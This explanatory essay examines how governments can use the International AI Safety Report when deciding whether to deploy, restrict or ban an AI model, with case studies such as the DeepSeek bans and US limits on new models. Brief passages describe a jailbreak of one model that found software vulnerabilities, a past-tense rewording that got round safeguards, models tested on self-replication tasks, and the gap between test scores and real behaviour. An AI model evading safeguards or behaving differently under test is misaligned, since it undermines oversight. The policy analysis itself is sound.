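# The International AI Safety Report as evidence for national decisions to deploy an AI model

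## What the Report is and how it is made

The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is a series of publications on general-purpose AI, meaning AI such as ChatGPT that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Independent experts write the Report under its Chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from nominees of governments and international organisations. The writers collect and weigh existing research but take no new measurements. Two full editions have appeared so far, in January 2025 and on 3 February 2026.

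The Report's main intended readers are policymakers. Some of them will face a deployment decision, which is a government's choice to use, buy, permit, restrict or refuse a particular AI model for a stated purpose. How far they can rely on the Report for such a decision depends partly on who controls its text and what those people set out to do.

### Origin and editions

The idea came out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed a global panel of experts the week before. In his summit speech (UK government, 2023), he traced the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The countries at the summit agreed to support what they then called a "State of the Science" report.

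The summit's chair set out the terms in a short statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The writers were to summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. The UK commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the most prestigious prize in computing), and promised to set up a secretariat. The statement lists the European Union and 29 countries, including China and the United States, as represented at the summit.

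*International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, an interim version by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul. It had 75 contributing experts, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96. Bengio writes in his foreword that the experts had added topics such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had reorganised the text for policymakers, partly by making the gaps in the evidence easier to see.

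In the autumn of 2025, Bengio and his lead writers began to issue Key Updates, shorter reports that come out between full editions, because they had concluded that one publication a year was too slow for the field. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 15 October, covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 25 November, covers technical safeguards and risk management.

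The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February and has a narrower scope than the first. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) announced that the edition's findings would inform the AI Impact Summit in India later that month. The series still has no long-term international host, and the UK government (2025) has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they choose one.

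### Who does what

The Chair has ultimate responsibility. Under the UK government's February 2024 rules (*International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024), he makes the final decisions on the scope, who joins the writing group, and the content, including its wording.

The Chair leads a writing team of over 30 people, most of whom work at universities, research institutes and think tanks. Lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl headed the team for the 2026 edition, together with three chapter leads. The "over 100 experts" usually mentioned in publicity for the Report include advisers and panel members as well as the writers. The writing team, under the Chair, had full discretion over the content, and no government signs off the text.

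Governments take part in the Report through its Expert Advisory Panel. The 2026 panel has nominees from 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries (Bengio, 2026). The 2025 panel had nominees from the same nations and organisations, plus a Commerce Department official from the United States, which has no nominee on the 2026 panel. Some nominees are civil servants and some are academics. In 2025, for example, Kenya's nominee came from its ICT ministry and India's from a technical university.

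The panel gives technical feedback only and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. The 2026 edition also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. So a ministry whose country has a seat on the panel cannot cite the Report as its government's position. The seat does give the country a chance to comment on drafts and a person at home who knows the document.

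Senior advisers, most of them well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, also comment, as do outside reviewers. For the 2026 edition, the outside reviewers included about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Firms whose products the Report discusses therefore see the text before publication and can correct errors or argue for kinder wording, though the writers need not accept it. No Chinese developer appears among the 2026 reviewers, a gap that matters to some buyers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed the 2025 edition, and the Report names several Chinese models as leading examples of general-purpose AI.

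The secretariat handles administration. It sits partly in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and partly in Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Its staff recruit writers, convene the panel, collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow. Beyond this administrative work, they advise the Chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. The British state commissioned the Report, owns the copyright and publishes it in a departmental series. Bengio writes in the 2025 foreword that the UK government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. Because the secretariat is partly a government office, that independence depends on the Chair's control of the text.

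### From first draft to final text

Once the Chair has settled the scope and appointed the team, the writers draft their sections from published evidence. The 2026 edition draws on work published before December 2025. External specialists in each subject review the early drafts.

The team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The 2024 rules call for at least two panel meetings per report, with the Chair presiding. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair then review the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate", in the words of Bengio and colleagues, but reviewers cannot themselves remove a sentence they object to.

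Under the rules, when panel members cannot agree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to find a consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. In a negotiated text, by contrast, one unhappy government can hold out for softer language. Agreement among the countries is therefore weaker than the long list of them might suggest, because a nominee may disagree without asking for a footnote.

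The UK government wrote these rules for the interim report and the first full edition, and asked for a review before any further reports. The 2026 edition describes the same sequence of reviewers, but the procedure for disputes may have changed.

### Purpose and contents

Bengio and colleagues intend the Report to support informed policymaking, and they make no specific policy recommendations. For example, the Report states that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describes what such frameworks contain, and notes that most are voluntary. It leaves governments to decide whether to make them compulsory.

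The International AI Safety Report addresses a problem for governments called the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to gather. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Report is meant to ease this dilemma by setting out what researchers know as concretely as possible and identifying what nobody knows yet.

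Three questions organise the 2026 edition, with a chapter for each:

- **What can general-purpose AI do now, and how might that change?** The first chapter explains how developers build these models, what the models are good and bad at, and how capabilities could develop by 2030. For the outlook the team used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios, which range from stagnation to acceleration.
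- **What emerging risks does it pose?** "Emerging" here means risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Four sections cover malicious use: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two cover malfunctions (unreliable output and loss of control), and two cover effects across society, on jobs and on human autonomy.
- **How can people manage the risks, and how well do the methods work?** The last chapter goes through the obstacles to risk management, current practices, technical safeguards, open-weight models and the ability of societies to absorb shocks.

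The Report is about 150 pages long before the glossary and references, but its sections follow a common pattern that makes it easier to search. Each opens with a box of key information, followed by a review of the evidence, changes since the previous edition, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers. According to the box on how developers build general-purpose AI, for example, recent gains have come increasingly from work done after a model's initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. An official with an hour could read only the boxes and policy challenges for the two or three relevant risks.

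### Some basic terms

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote in over 100 subjects. The First Key Update reports that the best models answered about 26% of them correctly as of August 2025, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. The scores come from the company Scale AI. Finding such scores, comparing them with other evidence and explaining their value as evidence is *synthesis*.

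The *model* is the trained network. The *system* is the model together with everything that makes it usable: its instructions, tools, input and output filters, and interface. A ministry that puts a chatbot on its tax website deploys a system. Two systems built on the same model can behave quite differently if one has a good filter and the other has access to taxpayers' files.

A *system card* is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The Report's glossary defines the closely related *model card* as a document with information such as a model's purpose, training data, test performance and safety features. The company that sells a model writes these documents, and either one is often the most detailed public source on the model.

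An *AI safety institute* is a state body that tests advanced models. One such body, UK AISI, provides operational support for the Report but does not run tests for the writers. The 2025 edition lists it under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute.

### Why countries that cannot test models turn to it

The Bletchley summit produced a second statement on the same day as the mandate for the Report. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI recognised the importance of working together to test new models. Only ten countries and the EU joined it. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda supported the Report but are not listed on the testing statement. Absence from that list is weak evidence that a country cannot test models, since China is absent too. Still, many governments have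 limited capacity to test a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). Proper testing requires access that the developer controls, a good deal of computing power, and specialists whom developers also want to hire. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI.

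A ministry in that position has to rely on other people's evidence. The system card comes from the seller, and a foreign safety institute chooses what to test and publish with its own government's priorities in view. These problems affect the Report less, because its writers are a mixed group with no common product to defend and had to consider comments from many countries. Anyone may also read and reuse the text free of charge. The Report covers subjects on which a small ministry may have no expert, and one official can hardly keep up with research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and labour markets at once.

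The panel also helps the findings reach national governments. Its members share and promote them in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice. In Australia, which joined the testing statement, the government's *International AI safety report 2026* page names the country's panel member (a research director at the national science agency), lists the Australian organisations that contributed, and summarises the main findings in a few lines.

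India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword to the 2026 edition that AI safety in India and the Global South is closely tied to institutional readiness, and that the Report should help its readers shape national strategies, which are broader than a decision about one model. The Report also cautions that risks may take different forms in different countries, because adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ. For example, most evaluations use only English, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the First Key Update, and the results may overstate how well a model works in other languages.

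## What a ministry must know before it decides on a model

A general finding, such as that AI models still make up facts, can support a national strategy, but a decision about one model requires evidence about that model and how it will be used. A health ministry that wants to put a chatbot in its clinics, for example, has to find out how often the version it is being offered gets doses wrong in the language its nurses speak. The ministry needs to be more certain of the answer when a wrong decision would be harder to undo.

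### Four kinds of decision

In the most ordinary case, officials use a model inside government, for example to summarise public submissions or draft letters. The ministry can train these users, monitor what they do and switch the system off, so mistakes usually stay small. Mistakes become more serious if officials start to rely on the model's output when they grant visas or stop benefits.

The pupils, patients or claimants who use a model in a public programme mostly did not choose it and may not notice when it is wrong. El Salvador, for example, announced in December 2025 that it would bring Grok, a chatbot from the US company xAI, into its public schools. A programme of that size is hard to reverse once teachers have built their lessons around it.

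A government can also restrict or ban a model that people already use by choice, which puts at risk the benefits those people get from it. Indonesia and Malaysia both blocked Grok in January 2026, a month after the Salvadoran announcement, because users were making sexual images of real people with it. The contrast with El Salvador makes some sense, because a classroom tutor and an image generator open to anybody can pose quite different risks even when they share a name and a model.

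Lastly, a government can ask or order a developer to limit a release, as the US government did twice in June 2026. This takes leverage over the developer, which in practice means that the developer is based in the country or badly wants to sell there. Most ministries will only experience such decisions as customers who lose access to a model or never get it.

### Eight questions

Whichever decision it faces, a ministry needs answers to much the same questions:

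- Which version is it, and in which configuration? Developers replace models under an unchanged product name, and a test of last spring's version without web search is weak evidence about today's version with it.
- What will people use it for, and who are they? A system that helps a tax lawyer find the right paragraph may be a poor adviser to a first-time taxpayer, who cannot check the answer.
- Which languages will they use? Good results in English may not carry over.
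- How often does it fail, and what does a failure cost? An error rate means little until somebody has put a price on the errors.
- Which safeguards hold, and against whom? A filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a determined criminal.
- Where do the data go? The ministry needs to know the country, who can read the data there, and whether the developer trains new models on them.
- What is the alternative? It could be the existing staff, a simpler program, another model or nothing at all.
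- How can the ministry withdraw? Somebody must have the authority to switch the system off, and something must take its place the next morning.

For a ministry considering a ban, some of these points are reversed. The alternative is whatever users would move to next, which could be a worse model with fewer safeguards, and withdrawing means lifting the ban.

Only the ministry and its supplier can answer most of the questions on the list. Outside research, including the research the Report collects, helps mainly with those about failures, languages and safeguards.

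### How three governments put these questions to their own officials

The United States, Canada and Australia all require some assessment before officials deploy AI, and their rules are a useful check on the list.

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees US federal agencies, sets their rules for using AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, somebody's rights, health or access to public services. This definition applies with or without human oversight, so AI can still be high-impact if a person signs off each decision.

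For high-impact uses, agencies must test before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system afterwards, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer the people affected a human review or appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies use the impact assessment to compare the expected benefit with current practice, describe the data and the model's capability, list the possible harms and costs, and schedule reassessments. A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in the development comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. The signature records who is accountable if the decision goes wrong, which the list of eight questions does not cover.

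Vought also covers the case of an agency that has no access to the underlying model or data. The agency must either query the service and observe the outputs, or send its own test data to the vendor and get the results back. Any ministry with an account and a few hundred typical cases can query the service. But if 300 representative cases produce no serious error, the ministry can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%. Sending the cases to the vendor gives weaker evidence, because the vendor runs the test and sees the questions.

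An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system. However, the agency's chief AI officer can exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, and can waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

Canada uses a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risks and 41 about mitigation. It places a project on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Projects at higher levels face stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they publish the final result. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope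 of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It presumably doesn't cover a chatbot that only helps officials polish their prose.

A ministry with little technical knowledge should notice how the scoring treats questions that officials cannot answer. Risk answers can add up to 169 points, and 107 of those come from questions about the impact of the decision and the data that the system uses. A department that scores at least 80% of the available mitigation points receives a 15% deduction. If officials do not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells them to select the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard then gets as little credit as possible. But it is a mistake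 for risk questions, because an official who does not know whether the algorithm will keep learning as people use it then picks the answer that makes the system look safest. The Secretariat does want every question answered, and the second round should catch some of these gaps. Still, anyone can reuse the tool for free, and a country that does so would do well to give unknown risks the highest score.

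Australia's rules come closest to the list. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets digital policy for the federal government, published them in December 2025, and agencies have until 15 December 2026 to put impact assessments in place for the uses they cover. According to the DTA, officials first rate the inherent risks of the proposed use. If all of them are low, the assessment can end there; otherwise a longer one follows. The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* policy requires agencies to finish the assessment and apply any agreed safeguards before they deploy. They must also revisit the assessment after a material change in the system's scope, usage or operation, and review high-risk uses at least once a year.

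Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), officials have to outline alternatives without AI, which may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. When they buy a model, the DTA suggests that they find out how it was evaluated, including the test data and benchmarks, and how the supplier handles new versions. They should also establish whether the supplier will host data overseas, under whose laws, and what controls the agency has if the system malfunctions. The DTA recommends setting specific, objective and verifiable acceptance criteria, which make it harder to declare a disappointing result good enough. Agencies should be ready to stop using the system quickly, for instance after a data breach. Much of this is advice rather than obligation, so a busy department could skip it.

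Languages are the only item on the list that none of the three governments gives its own heading. A ministry in a country where most people speak a language little used online would have to add one.

All three also assess a use or a project rather than a model. A model-specific verdict from a trusted body would therefore give an American, Canadian or Australian official only part of what the assessment requires. The official would still have to work out who will use the system, on what data and instead of what.

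### When evidence can change the decision

Gathering evidence takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only where the evidence might change what the ministry does.

Let *B* be the yearly benefit of deploying the system, compared with the best alternative. Let *L* be the loss if the system fails seriously, and *p* the probability that it does so in a given year. The ministry should deploy if

*B* > *p* × *L*

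and the critical probability, at which the two sides are equal, is

*p\** = *B* / *L*

If a system has a benefit of 10 million a year, in any currency, and a possible loss of 500 million, the critical probability of a serious failure is 10/500, or 2%. The ministry should go ahead if the actual probability is lower and refuse if it is higher.

The ministry should subtract the cost of everyday errors from *B* before it calculates anything else. If a tax chatbot gives 2 million answers a year, 3% of them are wrong, and each wrong answer costs 20 to put right, the errors cost 1.2 million a year.

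New evidence matters to the decision only if it moves *p* across the 2% threshold. If officials raise their estimate of *p* from 0.5% to 1% because of a study, the estimate has doubled but their decision stays the same. If another study leads them to raise it from 1.5% to 2.5%, the proportional increase is smaller, but they should now refuse a system they were about to buy. A finding so hedged that *p* could be on either side of 2% doesn't change their decision.

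A ministry can estimate how much better evidence is worth. If officials think *p* is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, the average is 2.75%, which is above the threshold, so without more evidence they should refuse to deploy. With a perfect test, they would learn which figure is right. Half the time it would be 0.5%, and they would deploy and gain 10 million less an expected loss of 2.5 million, or 7.5 million. The other half of the time they would refuse, as they would have done without the test. The test is therefore worth an average of 3.75 million for each year of use. Real tests are imperfect and worth less, but the figure gives a ministry some idea of what it could sensibly spend.

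A pilot is the obvious way to get this evidence for everyday errors, but it reveals very little about rare disasters, even if it is as exposed to them as the full service would be. After a year without a serious failure, the same officials should raise the chance that the lower figure is right from 50% to 51%, and their average estimate of *p* should fall from 2.75% to 2.70%. That estimate would still be above the threshold, but the officials would be under a good deal of pressure to expand a successful pilot.

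Evidence can also change the conditions of a deployment. Suppose *p* is 3%, so the ministry should refuse, and it then learns that having staff check every risky answer would cut *p* to 1% at a cost of 4 million a year. That cost would reduce the benefit to 6 million and the threshold to 1.2%, which is still above the new *p*, so the ministry should deploy with the checks. The ministry could also reduce the possible loss. If removing the system's access to taxpayers' files cut *L* from 500 million to 100 million, the threshold would rise to 10%, and the ministry could accept much weaker evidence about *p*.

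The government should ban a model only if the expected harm from it, beyond the harm from whatever people would use instead, is greater than the benefit they would give up.

The rule is crude. It treats a 2% chance of losing 500 million as no worse than a certain loss of 10 million, which may be reasonable for a large country but reckless for a small one whose whole health budget is 500 million. It also requires putting a money value on harms, such as a wrongful arrest, that people reasonably dislike pricing. And the law forbids some uses whatever the benefit. Even so, the rule separates what a ministry can estimate itself from what it can't. Its own staff can make a fair attempt at *B* and *L*, but *p* is harder and they need outsiders to estimate it.

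### What governments relied on in real decisions

Governments that have acted against named models have not, at least in public, estimated *p* at all.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data on servers in China (Garante privacy, *IA*, 2025). The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU data protection law did not apply to them.

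Two days after asking where the data go, the authority blocked the companies from processing the data of people in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives the reasons. The website still worked in Italy, so EU law did apply. The privacy policy was available only in English and did not state the legal basis for each kind of processing. The companies stored the data in China without the safeguards that EU law requires, and they had named no representative in the EU. The authority mentions no test of the model, and it did not need one to learn where the data go, because that information was in DeepSeek's own privacy policy.

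On 4 February, Australia ordered federal bodies to prevent the access, use or installation of DeepSeek products. The order appears in the Department of Home Affairs' official list of such orders, *Protective security directions under PSPF*. It covers government systems, whereas the Italian order protects the general public. The department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, acted on the advice of national security and intelligence agencies, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. She wrote that she had considered "threat and risks analysis" and found an unacceptable level of security risk. Her stated concern was that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data, which a foreign government could demand in ways that conflict with Australian law.

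State governments then adopted the federal finding. The South Australian Government (2025) gave its agencies a ruling on the same grounds, effective from 5 February, and the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* refers directly to the federal determination. Relying on another government's finding lets a ministry decide on a model with little effort and without testing it. This works best between governments that share a legal system and a view of who their adversaries are. A ministry in a country on good terms with China could read Foster's conclusion, but it could hardly check the intelligence advice behind it and might not share the concern.

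The wording of such bans matters too, because DeepSeek also publishes models that anyone can download. The Italian order binds two companies and the service they run, but does not address an Italian hospital that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, where the data can stay in the building. Victoria's guideline covers everything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which may well include such a copy. A government that objects only to where the data go can ban the service without banning downloaded copies.

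The two American cases concerned what a model could do. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was a binding export control directive, though press reports sometimes group it with the later request to OpenAI. Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which it says other public models could find without a jailbreak.

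Nearly everything public about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look weak. The company told reporters that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic dezactivează cele mai noi modele de IA*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. It did not think this justified withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replied on social media that some things matter more than revenue cycles and stock market valuations. Neither disputed that a jailbreak existed. In terms of the threshold rule, Anthropic was arguing that *B* was large and *p* small, and Davies that *L* was very large, so more testing might not have settled their disagreement.

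Anthropic writes that the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. A foreign ministry could have found those results reassuring, bought the model and still lost access to it. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon and had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, so a ministry that had already tried its service on one of them could have switched that evening.

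Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, only to a small group of customers. OpenAI agreed to this but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here* reported that about 20 companies got access at first, and that federal officials approved each one individually. The criteria for approval were unclear. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. International partners were due to get access from the following week.

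OpenAI's published test results did not obviously call for restraint. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* quotes the company as finding that the strongest of the three models stayed below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. Officials may have known more or wanted time to check. According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, an executive order signed that month asks developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review before release. A ministry abroad could not have worked out from this when it would get the model or what would count against it.

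The Report is not among the stated grounds for these decisions on DeepSeek, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The Italian authority cites data protection law and its correspondence with the companies, not the Report, although the 2025 edition had come out that same month. Foster's published reasons refer to security analysis. The American officials gave few reasons. The Report may still have influenced the decisions, since an official could learn from it what a jailbreak is or why cyber capabilities matter and never mention it in a legal order, which has to cite powers and breaches.

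## How evidence enters the Report without tests of its own

The Report's writers run no tests, so every measurement in it comes from someone else, often the company that sells the model. A ministry that looks to the Report for outside evidence of how likely a model is to fail may therefore find the seller's own measurements.

### What counts as evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for the 2026 edition as published scientific, technical and socioeconomic work. The published work it cites includes articles from *Nature* and *Science*, but also preprints (papers that researchers post online before a journal has reviewed them), government threat assessments, company blog posts and developers' own system cards. Peer review is evidently not required, and in this field it could hardly be, because a journal may take so long to publish a paper that newer models have replaced the one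 it describes.

The focus on published work excludes some evidence that governments would like to have. Data on biological and chemical risks is often classified, especially data on states' own use of AI. Researchers who study how AI could help with biological or chemical weapons also risk breaking national security laws or the treaties against those weapons. A government with a good intelligence service may therefore know things that the Report leaves out and that other governments can't identify.

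Developers test their models before release and publish the results in system cards. State bodies test some of the same models. UK AISI, for example, supplied the results for a chart of how well one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model handled tasks relevant to copying themselves onto new computers. Academics and non-profit groups usually work with models already on the market, and security companies report the attacks they detect. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity robust, but for risks from future capabilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

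### What the asterisk means

Some entries in the reference list have an asterisk, which marks them as "industry-affiliated". According to a note above the first entry, this means that a for-profit AI company published the work or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company.

In the section on cyberattacks, 32 of the 92 references (35%) have an asterisk. In the section on biological and chemical risks, 18 of the 81 references (22%) have one. These hand counts cover each section's text, boxes, tables and captions, and include each reference once.

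Sources with an asterisk are most common on topics where outsiders can see least. One table in the cyberattack section covers recent trends in attacks and AI's possible role in them. Of the 14 sources it cites, 11 have an asterisk. Several come from firms that sell protection against attacks, such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Check Point. These firms see real attacks that universities don't, but they also earn more when their customers are worried.

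A reference without an asterisk is not always independent, because the rule ignores who funded the work and who granted access to the model. The biological section cites two publications by the Frontier Model Forum, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an AI industry consortium, and neither has an asterisk. Bengio and colleagues also seem to have left the asterisk off some references that meet their own rule, including Google DeepMind's papers on AlphaFold and AlphaMissense, two AI models for biology. Counting these two papers and the Forum's two publications would raise the industry share of the biological section from 22% to 27%.

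An asterisk does not mean a result is wrong. Anthropic, for instance, reported that AI without the relevant safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon. A company has some reason to withhold such a finding, although it may also want to be known for powerful models and candour.

### One finding traced to its sources

The Report's list of key developments includes the finding that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Versions of this finding also appear in the executive summary, the introduction and the section on biological and chemical risks.

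That last section gives five references for the finding. Two are Anthropic system cards, one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and the other for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two are OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the fifth is Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. All five have an asterisk. In a separate box, Bengio and colleagues explain how each company reached its decision:

| Developer | Model | Developer's own threshold | Reason for extra safeguards |
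|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | AI Safety Level 3 | Tests found no definitive evidence of the capability, but further tests might |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking | "High capability" | Precaution, in the absence of definitive evidence |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Critical Capability Level | The model triggered an early warning alert |

In all three cases the company wrote the threshold, assessed its own model against it, decided what the result meant and published the account. The box names no outside tester, so an official has to check the cards to find out whether outsiders took part.

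The companies' reasons also differ more than the Report's summary suggests. Google DeepMind's alert went off because the model reached a level the company had set in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because their tests had not settled the question. The summary uses the phrase "could not rule out" for all three.

The Report's reviewers could check that the cards exist, that the quotations are accurate and that the finding goes no further than the cards, and they could point out conflicting research. But they could not check the measurements from the published record alone. Bengio and colleagues note that developers report the results of biological and chemical evaluations in varying detail, and sometimes withhold them altogether because they are sensitive. Some of these tests also need a model with its safeguards switched off, which outsiders can get only from the developer. Anthropic,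 Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reviewed the edition. Their staff could presumably have checked much more, but only for their own company's card.

The finding is reliable on what the companies did and the reasons they gave, since a company's own card is about the best source for that. It is much weaker evidence that the models would help a novice. A ministry could cite it to show that leading developers take the risk seriously, but not to show how large the risk is.

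### Whether review makes up for the missing tests

Expert review does not make a developer's measurement independent. Before the first reviewer sees a result, the company has chosen the task, the participants and the version of the model, and decided how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities and when to stop. Outsiders cannot start again with their own choices, because developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell.

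Citing one source repeatedly can make the evidence look broader than it is. Bengio and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in eight places in the biological section, including a box and a caption. It is their only source for the trial in which AI gave people substantial help. They also cite it, with two other sources, for the claim that "controlled studies and new benchmarks" suggest AI can offer more help than the internet alone. These passages rest partly on the same trial, but a reader could easily mistake them for separate evidence.

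Bengio and colleagues compare sources, which reveals disagreements that an official who read only Anthropic's card could miss. Anthropic's trial was an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with AI and without it. Bengio and colleagues compare it with two earlier uplift studies, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, which found little or no effect. They suggest that the earlier studies may have had too few participants, or unrepresentative ones, and that the studies quickly became outdated as models improved. They also cite experts who argue that novices would still find it hard to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures.

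Outside research sometimes supports a developer's result too. In a study without an asterisk, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The study measured knowledge rather than what a novice could achieve in a laboratory, so it doesn't replicate Anthropic's trial, but it supports the trial's result using a different method.

Clear wording can at least show readers who reported a figure. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a break-in. Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer reported" this, and the asterisked reference identifies the company.

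Review doesn't catch every mistake, though. In a US government competition, one AI system found 77% of the software vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, according to the main text of the cyberattack section. The executive summary gives the figure as 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Nobody knows how many other vulnerabilities the software contains, so an official who copied the figure from the summary would be claiming more than the competition showed.

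Synthesis helps most where several groups have independently measured the same thing. Where only one company has run the decisive test, the Report can put the result in context and warn about its limits, but that company's test is still the only source of the result. For an important claim, an official should count the separate tests behind it rather than the citations.

### The evaluation gap

Even independent tests can all be wrong in the same way. Pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

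They give three main reasons for the gap. Many tests don't measure what they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice exam, for example, may reward shortcuts that would be useless in practice. Good scores also don't guarantee good behaviour once people use the model. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. And testers cannot think of everything that users will try. Researchers have got round some models' safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

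Test results often overstate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than a test. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Tests can also understate danger. XBOW, a security company, connected GPT-5 to its own tools and reported that the model's hacking performance doubled.

This limits what a synthesis can achieve by collecting more tests. Suppose each of *n* tests has its own random error, with standard deviation *σ*, and that all of them share the same bias *b*. The average of the tests then has a typical error (the root mean square) of

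√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

If *b* and *σ* are both 10 percentage points, a single test has a typical error of about 14 points. With 25 tests, the error falls to about 10 points, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 10. Reducing the bias requires a different kind of test, such as observing the system with real users.

### Models that recognise a test

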